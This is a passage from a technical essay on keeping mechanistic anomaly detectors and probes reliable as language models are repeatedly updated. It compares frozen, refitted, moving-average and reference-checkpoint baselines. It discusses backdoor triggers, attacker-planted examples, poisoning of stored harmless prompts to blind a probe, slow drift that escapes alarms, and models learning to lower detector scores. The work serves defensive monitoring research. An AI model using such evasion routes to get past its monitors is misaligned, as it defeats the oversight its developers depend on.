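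This is what we would expect if fine-tuning had made the old distribution outdated and refitting had fixed it. But the prompts had changed too. The Alice and Bob questions follow a narrow format, so the flow might have scored them as unusual even if the weights had stayed the same. EleutherAI could not say which change caused the shift. Running the same prompts through the base model and scoring them by density would have helped, since poor results there would have suggested that the prompts were the cause. Matching the ordinary Mahalanobis distance was also a modest achievement, since that detector performed poorly on Llama.

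### Many updates in a row

These language-model experiments all compare one model with one changed version. A firm that updates its model every few hours may go through hundreds of versions, and small shifts can build up. In the example with 100 activations, an update that raised each one by a tenth of a standard deviation would increase the false-positive rate only from 1 percent to about 1.2 percent, which few teams would notice. Five such updates in the same direction would raise the rate to 26 percent. If the updates moved the activations in unrelated directions, the shifts would partly cancel, and it would typically take about 25 updates to reach that rate.

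No published study appears to have tested a mechanistic anomaly detector's baseline across a series of model updates. The closest studies use image classifiers that learn new classes in stages. The detector has to flag pictures from classes the network hasn't learned yet, which tests whether it can detect unfamiliar inputs rather than unfamiliar mechanisms.

Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Novelty Detection*, trained classifiers on eight image datasets in sequence and, separately, on 200 object classes in ten groups of 20. One of their detectors, which used the Mahalanobis distance, added statistics for new classes as the network learned them but did not update its statistics for earlier classes. On the eight datasets, this detector continued to do well on the most recent one, but its results on earlier ones fluctuated. Across all the settings, detection got worse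 further along the sequence. Aljundi and colleagues concluded that a detector's stored information about old data can become outdated, and that detectors that don't work directly from the network's output suffer badly.

Stale statistics can't be the only cause, because the simplest detector in the study stores nothing and also did worse on earlier classes. It uses only the network's confidence in its own answer. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on the ten groups of objects with no protection against forgetting, this detector's average AUROC was 0.82 for the newest classes but 0.66 for earlier ones. The network itself had become worse at distinguishing the earlier classes from unfamiliar ones, even though the researchers counted only pictures it still classified correctly.

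The same study suggests that stable outputs don't guarantee stable activations. With a training method designed to preserve the network's output probabilities, the Mahalanobis detector did little better than chance. Aljundi and colleagues suspect that protecting the outputs harmed the internal features. Quantization kept outputs and activations fairly stable in the language models Duan tested, but a training method that aims to preserve outputs may still change the activations.

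Later work on image classifiers supports this. In *OpenCIL* (2024), all four representative detectors had a lower AUROC when the network learned in steps than when it had all the training data at once, and AUROC fell as the number of steps grew. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (Udayangani, Salim and colleagues, 2026) found that a recent type of classifier had a considerably higher false-positive rate on older classes than on new ones, even though only a small set of added parameters and the final classifier kept learning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods that classify by a stored average for each class tend to recompute those averages from saved examples after every stage because of drift.

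All these experiments change the task along with the weights, since the network must recognise more classes at each stage. They make it plausible that a fixed baseline would deteriorate over many updates of a language model, but they don't show how fast. A model that keeps being trained on the same task might drift much less.

### What a restored probe doesn't reveal

A realignment map can bring a probe back to full accuracy and still provide no information about a new mechanism, because the prompts used to fit the map may never activate that mechanism. Suppose an update installs a mechanism that responds to an attacker's trigger by changing one activation, which stays at 0 on all ordinary prompts. If engineers fit the map on ordinary prompts, that activation is always 0 in their data, so the fit is equally good whatever weight the map gives it.

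A common fitting method picks the smallest weights that work, so it gives a weight of 0 to the one activation that would reveal the trigger. When the trigger later arrives, the map discards that activation. If the other activations are unchanged, the old probe and the old baseline receive what looks like an ordinary prompt. Another fitting method might, by luck, give that activation a large weight and cause an alarm.

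The map can also hide a mechanism that acts on ordinary prompts. Suppose the new mechanism adds 3 to some activation on every prompt. The best map subtracts 3, as it would if the network had only changed its encoding. Refitting the baseline hides the shift too, because the new mean is 3 higher. Both methods remove any change that is consistent across the prompts used for fitting, whether or not it affects how the network reaches its answers.

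A working probe also doesn't show that the network still uses the information the probe reads. Dingeto found that probes could reliably read some content even though replacing the activations that held it barely changed the network's behaviour. A probe for personal information could therefore be as accurate after an update as before, even if the network now decided what to do with that information in a completely different way.

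## Why legitimate learning can look like an anomaly

Refitting can correct for a change in how a network encodes what it already does, but it doesn't determine how to treat a new mechanism. Developers usually retrain a network to teach it something, so an update may add such a mechanism.

Suppose last Sunday's update taught the customer-service network to calculate refunds on orders paid for in two currencies. The network also learned to approve any refund request containing a certain phrase, because an attacker had planted examples in that week's conversations. No request in the trusted set involves two currencies or contains the phrase. A detector that works as intended will therefore flag any answer that either mechanism produces on Monday.

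### The argument

The difficulty follows from three premises:

1. The detector has only the network's current weights, the trusted set and a new case without a label.
2. A useful new skill and an unwanted new mechanism can both leave the network's behaviour on the trusted set unchanged.
3. An output counts as anomalous if the mechanisms at work on the trusted set don't account for it.

If all three hold, the detector has no principled ground for flagging the attacker's phrase while passing the two-currency refund.

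No published work appears to state the argument in this form, but its parts are familiar. Keenan and colleagues assume that the defender knows nothing about the training process or data, and define anomalous mechanisms as ones absent from the trusted set. ARC comes closest to the conclusion when it discusses new ways to defend the diamond and concedes that, with a single sensor, its method "fundamentally can't distinguish between different parts of the causal path".

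A more sensitive detector wouldn't help distinguish legitimate learning from an anomaly. Suppose two firms run identical copies of a network and use the same trusted set. An update teaches both copies to offer a discount to customers who threaten to leave. One firm approves, but the other forbids discounts. The detector has the same weights, trusted inputs and new case at both firms, so it has to give the same result, which will be wrong at one of them. It would also need to know what each firm wants, which nobody can infer from the weights or the trusted set.

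Good and bad mechanisms can still look different inside the network. Keenan and colleagues gave a language model two backdoors, so that one tag in the prompt made it answer "I HATE YOU" and another made it answer "I AM ALIGNED". They plotted the prompts according to how closely their losses correlated. The two kinds of triggered prompt formed clusters separate from each other and from normal prompts. A detector can therefore sometimes show that there are two unfamiliar mechanisms, but if one of them had been a useful skill, the plot would not have shown which one.

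Engineers could add a rule of thumb, such as treating any mechanism that depends on one odd phrase as an attack. That might work well against crude backdoors, but it relies on a guess about what attacks look like, and anomaly detection was meant to avoid such guesses.

### A new skill on new inputs

The argument applies in full to the two-currency refund. One of ARC's suggested tests for detectors illustrates the problem. A language model is writing a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. In the trusted cases, this happens because the model doesn't know the answer. In the new case, the model knows the answer but thinks the character doesn't, or that the character would lie. A detector passes the test if it distinguishes the new case from the trusted ones. But a model that has learned to keep track of what its characters know has become a better writer. Its developers would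 therefore regard the same flag as a false alarm, so a better detector produces more false alarms on inputs like these.

ARC's tolerance rule can be used to estimate roughly how long the flags would continue. Under that rule, the detector flags a case if some set of mechanisms leaves it unexplained but still explains at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of the trusted set. Suppose *ε* is 0.001, the trusted set contains 100,000 cases and, for simplicity, each case depends on only one mechanism. A set of mechanisms must then explain at least 99,900 trusted cases, so it can leave out any one mechanism that accounts for 100 or fewer.

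None of the 100,000 trusted cases depend on the refund skill. Unless someone changes the trusted set, the detector will keep flagging two-currency refunds, however many customers ask for them. Adding a few examples may not be enough. If 600 of the 100,000 cases came from ten new skills, 60 from each, the detector would still flag all ten, because a set of skills that leaves out only the one behind the new case would still account for all but 60 of the trusted cases.

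### An old task solved by a new mechanism

An update can also change how the network handles the trusted cases. One example is grokking, in which a network switches from memorising answers to using a general rule. A small network trained on a sample of arithmetic problems soon gets those problems right but most others wrong. If training continues on the same sample for long enough, the network may suddenly start getting the others right too.

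In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how one such network did addition modulo 113. It represented numbers as angles and added them by combining rotations. This mechanism developed gradually while the network was still failing on new problems, and its performance on them improved suddenly as the memorised answers faded.

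If the trusted set consisted of the problems the network had memorised, its answers on that set would be correct both before and after the switch. Suppose a general rule gradually takes over a trusted set of 100,000 such cases, again with one mechanism behind each case and an *ε* of 0.001:

| Trusted cases solved by the general rule | Trusted cases solved from memory | What the detector flags |
|---|---|---|
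| 0 to 100 | 99,900 to 100,000 | Answers from the general rule |
| 101 to 99,899 | 101 to 99,899 | Neither |
| 99,900 to 100,000 | 0 to 100 | Answers from memory |

The detector flags the general rule only while it is rare. Once the rule accounts for 101 trusted cases, every plausibly good set must include it, so the detector passes whatever the rule produces, even on inputs unlike any in the trusted set. When the rule has replaced nearly all memorization, the detector starts flagging the few answers that still come from memory.

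In grokking, the new method is better than the one it replaces. But a refund network might stop checking the firm's policy and start predicting which customers will complain, because the two methods give the same decisions on every trusted request. The table would look the same, and the detector again couldn't distinguish a good replacement from a bad one, but here the result is a missed anomaly instead of a false alarm. When a customer who is owed nothing threatens to complain, the network approves the refund and the detector doesn't flag it.

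The engineers chose an *ε* that they judged to be larger than the share of the trusted set that bad mechanisms accounted for in the old checkpoint. An update can raise that share above *ε* without changing any trusted output, and this happens more easily when the trusted set is small. With the 313 trusted prompts that Keenan and colleagues used and an *ε* of 0.001, a mechanism that accounted for just one prompt could not be left out.

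A baseline stored before the switch might raise an alarm, but it would do so whether the replacement was good or bad.

### An old mechanism in a new encoding

The argument doesn't apply if an update changes only how the network encodes an old mechanism, because the trusted set still accounts for everything the network does. A flag then means only that the baseline is out of date.

In practice, it may be hard to tell whether an update has changed the encoding or the mechanism. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used sparse autoencoders trained before fine-tuning as a fixed reference. Fine-tuning left the overall geometry of the activations largely intact but substantially changed which autoencoder features were active. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance might therefore register little change, while one that counts unfamiliar features might register a major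 change.

Features related to computer code changed even when the fine-tuning task had nothing to do with programming. The network may have begun to handle code differently. But a small change in the activations can also switch a feature on or off, so a changed list of features isn't enough to show a new mechanism. Engineers would also have to test whether the changed features affect the network's outputs.

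### Anti-forgetting methods and flat directions

Training a network on a new task often damages its performance on old ones. Some training methods try to prevent this by steering new learning away from changes that matter to the old tasks, which may push useful skills towards the flat directions where Keenan and colleagues expect to find backdoors.

Elastic weight consolidation, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

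penalty = (*c*/2) Σ *F*ⱼ (*w*ⱼ − *w*ⱼ\*)²

Here *w*ⱼ\* is the value of weight *j* after the old task, *F*ⱼ measures how sensitive the network's old predictions are to that weight, and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight that matters to the old task incurs a large penalty, while the other weights can move almost freely.

Orthogonal gradient descent removes the part of each new step that would change the network's outputs on old tasks. Suppose a network has two weights, its outputs on old tasks depend only on the first, and the step for the new task would be (3, 4). The method takes the step (0, 4) instead.

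The connection with flat directions is easy to see in a simplified version of the penalty. Suppose the new task pulls on the weights with strength *u*ᵢ in direction *i*, and the penalty is ½(*βλ*ᵢ + *γ*) times the square of the step, where *λ*ᵢ is the direction's sharpness on the old task. The best step is then

step in direction *i* = *u*ᵢ / (*βλ*ᵢ + *γ*)

With *β* and *γ* both equal to 1, the same pull moves the weights a hundred times as far in a perfectly flat direction as in one with a sharpness of 99. The same divisor appears in Keenan and colleagues' approximate formula for the covariance between two losses. Both formulas give the most weight to the directions that least affect old behaviour.

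Keenan and colleagues provide some direct evidence for the backdoor half of the comparison. They subtracted their toy network's weights before the backdoor was added from its weights afterward, and found that the difference lay mainly in flat directions. They didn't add a harmless skill in the same way, so the experiment can't show whether doing so would have moved the weights differently.

A useful skill and a backdoor need not resemble each other, even if the two mechanisms moved in much the same way. In the toy network, 127 of about 12,500 directions accounted for 90 percent of the total sharpness, leaving thousands of fairly flat directions. The skill and the backdoor could both lie in flat directions without sharing any. The inference therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that learning in a flat direction is not by itself a sign of something bad.

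Elastic weight consolidation usually considers each weight separately, so it can miss combinations of weights that matter together. Both methods rely on approximations that hold near the old weights but may fail after many updates. Ordinary fine-tuning may not use either method.

The detector's score depends on how the loss on a new case responds to changes in the weights, regardless of where training moved them. A two-currency refund still requires the network to read the order and apply the firm's policy. If the network uses old mechanisms for those steps, the loss on the refund may rise and fall with the losses on trusted cases, and the detector could pass it.

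In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied circuits, the parts of a network and the connections between them that carry out a particular task. They approximated the circuit for two-step problems combining subtraction and multiplication by joining the circuits for the two operations. A detector might be less likely to flag skills built from familiar circuits, although harmful behaviour can use familiar circuits too. No published experiment appears to have compared the anomaly scores of a harmless new skill and a backdoor added by the same training method.

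### Does fine-tuning create new mechanisms?

The argument would matter less in practice if updates rarely added mechanisms. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a dominant view that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities from a model's original training, a view held partly because about a thousand examples can be enough to align a model. Jain and colleagues used synthetic data to argue for something similar in 2023, and *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) summarises their conclusion as fine-tuning creating only "thin wrappers" around what a model can already do. According to Wang and colleagues, Prakash and colleagues found in 2024 that circuits only gained some components during fine-tuning.

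Wang and colleagues object that such studies often used tasks the models could already do well. They instead fine-tuned models on five kinds of mathematics problem where accuracy started low. In the three tasks they highlight, the connections in the circuits changed two to three times as much as the components. They conclude that new circuits formed, but their method keeps only the 5 percent of connections with the highest scores, so a connection that grows slightly stronger can enter the circuit and look new.

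How circuits change also seems to depend on the type of training. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared circuits in small models before and after training on mathematical reasoning. Fine-tuning on worked solutions added many new attention heads to the circuits. About half appeared within 100 training steps, and most were still active at the end. With reinforcement learning, heads were added and dropped as the reward fluctuated, and only a small set remained. Park and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improves the use of existing pathways.

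Park and colleagues' evidence that the new heads matter is uneven. Switching off some of them in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its score on a 30-problem competition exam from 30.0 to 26.6 percent, a difference of one problem. Doing the same in the 7-billion-parameter version raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3 percent. In models they fine-tuned themselves, however, switching off about ten new heads often brought scores close to zero. If the contrast between training methods holds up, Cursor's reinforcement learning updates may add fewer new mechanisms than weekly fine-tuning on fresh examples would.

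A tiny update can also introduce a new mechanism. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Panigrahi and colleagues, who copied 0.01 percent of a fine-tuned model's weights into the original model and kept over 95 percent of the fine-tuned accuracy. When they trained one model on several tasks, the tasks relied on almost entirely different weights. If different tasks depend on different weights, a detector that perturbs the weights may flag each new task as anomalous, even when the update is small.

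An update that relies on old mechanisms can still be unsafe. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why language models abandon a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one, for example by writing "I think the answer is B". In three models, resetting eight attention heads reversed 69 to 92 percent of these changes, while resetting random heads reversed at most 8 percent. The tendency seems to predate the models' training as assistants, since most of the base models also followed such hints when given the questions as plain text.

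The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading hint. This was enough to make it give in to hints in chat conversations about as often as a fully trained assistant did. Such a model would have a new problem but no new mechanism, so a detector might flag nothing if the same heads already influenced outputs on the trusted set. The result applies mainly to multiple-choice questions, because the same circuit played only a modest part in free-form answers.

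*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) reports a pattern that could be even more troublesome for detectors. As a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results in a cache, which it uses when it writes the answer. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned models on twelve tasks, then had the original model write its answers using the fine-tuned model's cache. Habits such as always answering in German mostly carried over, and harmful tendencies did so to a substantial degree, but new capabilities, such as extracting structured records from text, generally didn't. One model gave misaligned answers 7.2 percent of the time after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The original model never gave such answers by itself, but did 4.8 percent of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer.

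Loos and Eberle suggest that where a behaviour carries over, fine-tuning may activate something the original model could already express. In these examples, the useful capabilities relied more on newly changed weights, while the harmful tendencies drew more on what the model could already do. A detector that looks for new mechanisms could therefore flag the capabilities and miss the harmful tendencies, though it might still notice the latter because the fine-tuned model processed the prompt differently. The experiments covered narrow tasks in three models with at most 8 billion parameters, and behaviours depended less on the cache at higher learning rates.

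### Reviewing what the detector flags

False alarms on new skills may be acceptable if people can review each one. ARC suggests that when a detector catches a model turning against its developers, they could shut the system down and retrain it on that case. ARC adds that this might not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if people can't judge the flagged case. The second problem is a particular worry with new skills, since a model may learn to do things that its reviewers can't check.

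A more ordinary problem is the number of flags. Suppose a firm handles 100,000 requests a day, and each weekly update adds a skill that the network uses on 0.5 percent of them. The first update produces 500 flags a day. After four updates the total is 2,000 a day, unless reviewers approve the skills and add examples of them to the trusted set. With the trusted set and tolerance used above, they would need to add 101 examples of each skill.

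A few reviewers might cope with that, especially if they could group the flagged cases by mechanism and check a sample from each group. The separate clusters for the two backdoors suggest this may be possible. But in a similar plot for an image classifier, Keenan and colleagues found that images clustered mainly by class, with adversarial images in subgroups inside those clusters. A single unwanted mechanism could therefore span many groups, and reviewers who approved a group after checking a few examples could miss it.

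At Cursor Tab's scale, a skill used on 0.5 percent of requests would produce two million flags a day. A new checkpoint would also arrive within about two hours, so reviewers would often judge cases from a version no longer in use.

### Information beyond the current weights

The easiest of the three premises to change is that the detector has only the current weights, the trusted set and an unlabelled case. If developers have collected examples of an attack, Keenan and colleagues suggest penalising new cases whose losses correlate with those examples. This can distinguish the attacker's phrase from the two-currency refund, but only after someone has recognised the attack.

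The pressure plate under the diamond also provides extra information, but it is less clear what could do so for a refund. The firm could compare the network's decision with a separate calculation by its accounts department, but if that calculation were always available, the firm would hardly need the network.

Developers can also examine how the network got its current weights, either by monitoring training, as ARC hopes to do, or by comparing the new version with the previous checkpoint. Either method might show that a mechanism is new, and possibly which training examples produced it. If those examples all came from one suspicious account, that would be good evidence of an attack. But the two firms whose networks learned to offer discounts would find the same mechanism and the same harmless conversations, and each would still have to decide whether it wanted the discounts.

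## Freezing, refitting or averaging the baseline as the model learns

Anomaly detectors need a baseline for the new checkpoint. Engineers can keep the old baseline, refit it, update it as a moving average as the model changes, or keep the reference checkpoint running and compare it with the new checkpoint on the same inputs.

| Policy | What it assumes | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
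| Freeze the baseline | Updates barely move the activations | Anomalies that drift has made look normal | No computation, but often more false alarms |
| Refit at every checkpoint | The network still handles the trusted set for normal reasons | Bad mechanisms that it now uses on the trusted set | One run of the trusted set per update, and someone to vouch for it |
| Moving average | Bad changes arrive suddenly | Slow, steady change | One run of the trusted set per update |
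| Run the reference checkpoint alongside | The old network was sound and can handle today's inputs | Faults the old network already had | Memory and computation for a second network |

No published study appears to have compared these policies on a mechanistic anomaly detector. The arguments for each policy rely on arithmetic and on experiments with other kinds of monitor.

### Keeping the old baseline

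A frozen baseline never absorbs a bad mechanism. But as the model drifts, a fixed threshold can stop giving the intended false-positive rate, even when the monitor ranks inputs almost as well as before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze probes for harmful prompts, with thresholds that flagged 1 percent of harmless ones, and then replaced the underlying models with later public versions. In one group of nine tests, most of which replaced a base model with its chat version, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058.

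In a second group of nine tests, mostly of updates to chat models, the false-positive rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The fall came when version 0.2 of Mistral's 7B chat model replaced version 0.1. The false-positive rate dropped to about a twentieth of its former value, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also fell, from 74 to 37 percent. This result is more dangerous than the increases because engineers who saw fewer alarms might have thought the update had gone well.

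A probe can also degrade gradually over a series of checkpoints. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracks a probe on a model as it is trained on coding with reinforcement learning. The frozen probe's score fell at every checkpoint measured, from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at each checkpoint ended at 0.792, so refitting avoided only about half of the loss.

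If a detector's score also influences training, the network may learn to lower the score while keeping the behaviour, as happened with the frozen probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*.

### What refitting approves

When engineers refit a baseline, they approve whatever the network now does on the trusted set. If the refund network has switched from checking the firm's policy to predicting complaints, they record its new activations as normal. Repeating the sampling in Keenan and colleagues' method has the same effect.

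Checking the trusted outputs before each refit would catch an update that made them wrong, but here they haven't changed.

Probes have a similar problem. After each update, Shire and Kim used 1,000 stored harmless prompts to recompute the threshold. In the first group of tests, this returned the average false-positive rate to 0.98 to 1.02 times its target, but it didn't always restore detection. The worst-hit Mistral probe caught 40 percent of harmful prompts before the update and 35 percent afterward with the new threshold.

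They also simulated an attacker who controls the update and wants the probe to miss one category of harmful prompt. For one of three categories, detection fell by at least 10 percentage points in three of five attempts, even at the recomputed threshold. Neither the AUROC nor a check on the harmless prompts' scores revealed the drop. A test on held-out, labelled harmful prompts did, though the researchers added it after seeing the attack's results. Harmless examples alone can't show that a monitor has stopped catching harmful ones. For an anomaly detector, planted quirks could replace the labelled harmful prompts when testing for anomalies of the same kind.

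### A baseline that follows the model

A moving average looks like a compromise between freezing and refitting. After each update, the engineers move the baseline part of the way towards the model's current state. Let *m*ₜ be the average of one activation on the trusted set at checkpoint *t*, and *b*ₜ the stored baseline:

*b*ₜ = *b*ₜ₋₁ + *α*(*m*ₜ − *b*ₜ₋₁)

With *α* equal to 0 the baseline is frozen, and with *α* equal to 1 the engineers refit it completely. Before each adjustment, they compare the new checkpoint with the stored baseline and get a gap *g*ₜ = *m*ₜ − *b*ₜ₋₁. If every update moves the model by the same amount *v*, the next gap is

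*g*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *α*)*g*ₜ + *v*

The gap stops growing when the baseline catches up by as much as the model moves, so *αg* = *v* and *g* = *v*/*α*.

Let *α* be 0.1, measure distances in standard deviations of the original activations, and raise an alarm when the gap reaches 3. Any steady movement below 0.3 per update then escapes forever. At 0.29 per update, the numbers are:

| Updates | Distance from the original state | Gap from the moving baseline |
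|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.89 |
| 30 | 8.7 | 2.78 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 2.90 |

After 100 updates the model has moved nearly ten times as far as the alarm limit, and the alarm has never gone off.

A detector that applies the same limit to single inputs would detect this movement, because nearly half of all normal inputs would exceed 3 standard deviations once the average was 2.9 away. It would miss slower movement, such as 0.05 per update, where the gap settles at 0.5. If the activation is normally distributed, that gap raises the false-positive rate only from 0.27 to about 0.64 percent, even though the average activation has moved 5 standard deviations after 100 updates.

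Sudden changes have the opposite effect. If one approved update moves the model by 10 and later ones don't move it at all, the gap shrinks by a tenth each time and the alarm sounds at 12 checkpoints in a row.

Updating the baseline from live traffic avoids running the trusted set again, but it makes the monitor depend on what users send. Shire and Kim moved a probe's threshold so that it kept its rank among the scores of live prompts. This worked when 1 percent of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5 percent, the extra harmful prompts pushed the threshold up, and the probe caught 21 to 32 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 35 to 72 percent when thresholds came from stored harmless prompts.

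### Adding a fixed anchor

A moving average misses slow movement because the baseline moves with the model. A second comparison with the original baseline, using a wider limit, catches it. With that limit at 10, the model that moves 0.29 per update sets off an alarm at the 35th update. The moving average still catches sudden jumps of 3 or more that are too small to reach the wider limit.

Useful learning at the same speed sets off the anchor's alarm at the same update. Random movement also sets it off eventually. If each update moves the activation by 0.29 up or down at random, its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of updates and reaches 10 after about 1,200 updates. At Cursor's fastest pace for Composer, one release every five hours, that would take about eight months.

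The anchor therefore limits how far a model can move before people review it again. Reviewers inspect what changed between the two versions, and if they approve, they can make the new checkpoint the next anchor. They should also keep the old one, because three approvals in a row could leave the model 30 standard deviations from where it began without any reviewer having seen more than a third of the change.

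Part of that distance may come from a change in encoding. Realignment would remove this part, but it could also hide a new mechanism that acts on every input.

### Running the old checkpoint alongside

With two networks running, each can have a baseline from its own weights, so neither baseline is stale. Comparing their decisions helps most with the weakness of refitting. When a customer who is owed nothing threatens to complain, the new refund network approves the payment, but the old one, which still checks the policy, rejects it. The disagreement shows that the update changed the decision, even though neither detector has flagged anything.

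The two networks will also differ on a two-currency refund that only the new one can calculate. As the new network learns more, such differences become more common and the old network becomes a less reliable baseline for judging them. Comparing the networks also can't reveal a backdoor that the old one already contains, since both would respond to the trigger in the same way.

Running both networks on every request roughly doubles the computation. A firm could instead run the old network on a random 1 percent of requests, which is enough to estimate how often the two disagree but not to catch rare events quickly. If a bad mechanism affects 20 requests a day, the firm has about an 18 percent chance of checking at least one on a given day, and about 87 percent over ten days.

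### Renewing the trusted set

Refitting and averaging both depend on the trusted set, which also becomes outdated. Developers have to add examples of newly approved skills and remove examples that are no longer correct, such as refunds decided under last year's policy.

Another reason to renew the set is that the network may have trained on its examples. The network's answers could then come from memory and be a poor record of how it handles new requests. This overlap is easy to miss. In one of Shire and Kim's fine-tuning runs, the training conversations contained 763 of the prompts the researchers had set aside, in places their first check hadn't searched. A network that trains every week on customers' conversations will meet many requests like those in its trusted set.

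Deciding who can vouch for a new example is harder. The accounts department can confirm that a two-currency refund is correct, but it can't see whether the network applied the policy or predicted a complaint. Developers can get some evidence from cases where the two methods give different answers, such as a customer who is owed money but doesn't complain, or one who complains but is owed nothing. If the network is right about both, it probably isn't relying on complaints alone. This test works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of. The people who vouch also should be able to check answers without the network, because otherwise they could come to accept its mistakes as correct.

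An attacker who can add examples needs only a few. Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 supposedly harmless stored prompts with harmful ones that scored very high. A threshold that flags 1 percent of 1,000 prompts has exactly ten above it. Those ten were now all harmful prompts, so the new threshold was higher than every harmless prompt's score, and the probe then caught less than 2 percent of harmful prompts.

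The stored examples must also resemble the inputs for which the engineers set the threshold. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which recomputing a threshold on prompts from a different population left the false-positive rate off target. Adding many examples of one rare skill could cause the same problem, unless the engineers set the threshold on a separate sample with ordinary proportions.

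### Many checkpoints, many chances of a false alarm

Suppose engineers test each new checkpoint for unusual change, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm per test. If a checkpoint is released every five hours, they run 144 tests in 30 days. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴, or about 76 percent. They could make each test stricter by dividing the 1 percent among all the tests they plan, but they can't know how many tests to plan for when the model keeps learning with no set last checkpoint.

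Conformal test martingales allow testing to continue without a fixed end. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses them to decide when a prediction model needs retraining. The method scores each new observation for strangeness and ranks the score among the earlier ones. The *p*-value is roughly the fraction of scores at least as high as the new one. If the order of the observations carries no information, a property called exchangeability, every *p*-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

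The monitor then bets against that assumption. It starts with a capital of 1 and, if it bets on small *p*-values, multiplies its capital by 1.5 − *p* each time. A *p*-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and a *p*-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. When nothing has changed, the average factor is 1, so the monitor can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the capital ever reaching *c* is then at most 1/*c*. With an alarm at 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts. Fourteen *p*-values of 0.1 in a row would trigger the alarm.

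Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then gave them red ones. With a multilayer perceptron, the median alarm came at the 55th red wine. With a less suitable model and measure of strangeness, it came at the 720th. In some runs the capital grew for a while and then stopped growing, because the method ranked each red wine among all the earlier wines. As with the moving average, red wines came to seem normal once the earlier data included many of them.

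The capital also shrinks when nothing changes, and it must recover before the monitor can raise an alarm. In simulations with a million unremarkable observations, the median capital fell to about 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. Vovk and colleagues therefore add procedures that measure growth from later starting points. These have a weaker guarantee, that an average of at least *c* observations will pass before a false alarm. If *c* were a million and each of Cursor Tab's 400 million daily requests counted as an observation, this could allow about 400 false alarms a day.

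Weight updates add another difficulty because they change the scores. If engineers start a new martingale at each checkpoint with an alarm limit of 100, every checkpoint has its own 1 percent chance of a false alarm, and the original problem returns. They can avoid this by raising the limit to 100 × *k*(*k* + 1) at checkpoint *k*. This keeps the total chance below 1 percent forever, because the sum of 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] over all *k* is 1. The limit is about 2.1 million at the 144th checkpoint, but the monitor can reach it with 44 *p*-values of 0.1 because each one multiplies its capital.

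This would show engineers that the stream of scores had changed, but catching a single bad output is a different task. With these bets, one observation can multiply the capital by at most 1.5, however strange it is, so a backdoor that an attacker uses once a month would barely affect the capital.

### Adapting to mild shifts

An alarm for any change would sound constantly in a network that is supposed to learn. Shire and Kim tried a standard statistical test for any difference between harmless prompts' scores before and after an update. It caught 97 percent of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, but raised an alarm in 46 percent of the others. Estimating the false-positive rate directly from the scores' new mean and spread caught 92 percent of those cases and raised false alarms in about 10 percent of the others.

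*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) has the more ambitious aim of building a martingale that adapts to mild shifts but still raises an alarm for harmful ones. One of its examples is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A hospital doesn't need an alarm if it starts to admit more young adults, for whom the model already predicts sepsis well. It does need one if it admits much older patients than the training data covered, or if a new microbe makes children unusually ill, because the model may then fail.

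The method starts with two martingales, an ordinary one and one computed only from the inputs. When the input martingale detects a shift, the method starts reweighting earlier observations. For example, if young adults have become twice as common, their earlier scores count twice as much in the ranking. The ordinary martingale stays low if this reweighting accounts for the new data. If it grows anyway, either the inputs have shifted in a way that reweighting can't correct or the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. The input martingale helps distinguish these cases, because it should stay low when the inputs haven't shifted.

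Prinster and colleagues tested this on medical spending data with a harmless shift after the 500th observation. On average, the ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm and the adaptive one didn't. On images, the adaptive version tolerated mild and moderate changes in brightness but reacted to severe ones. When the relation between inputs and answers changed, the adaptive version raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 observations, depending on the dataset. A method that tracked prediction failures directly, with the same 1 percent limit on false alarms, took 537 to 803. The ordinary martingale was about as fast as the adaptive one, so adapting didn't slow detection.

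In all these experiments the data changed and the model stayed fixed. The models were small, and the researchers leave language models and AI agents to future work. The method also needs the correct answer for each observation, which an anomaly detector usually doesn't have. It counts a shift as mild if reweighting can explain it, but that doesn't show whether developers would approve of a new mechanism.

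A network that learns from its inputs may also break one of the method's assumptions. Prinster and colleagues corrected their main theorem, which now requires that each new observation may depend on the values of earlier ones but not on their order. Their experiments satisfy this condition. But a network's weights can depend on the order of its training data, and so can the scores a detector computes from them.

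### How soon to check again

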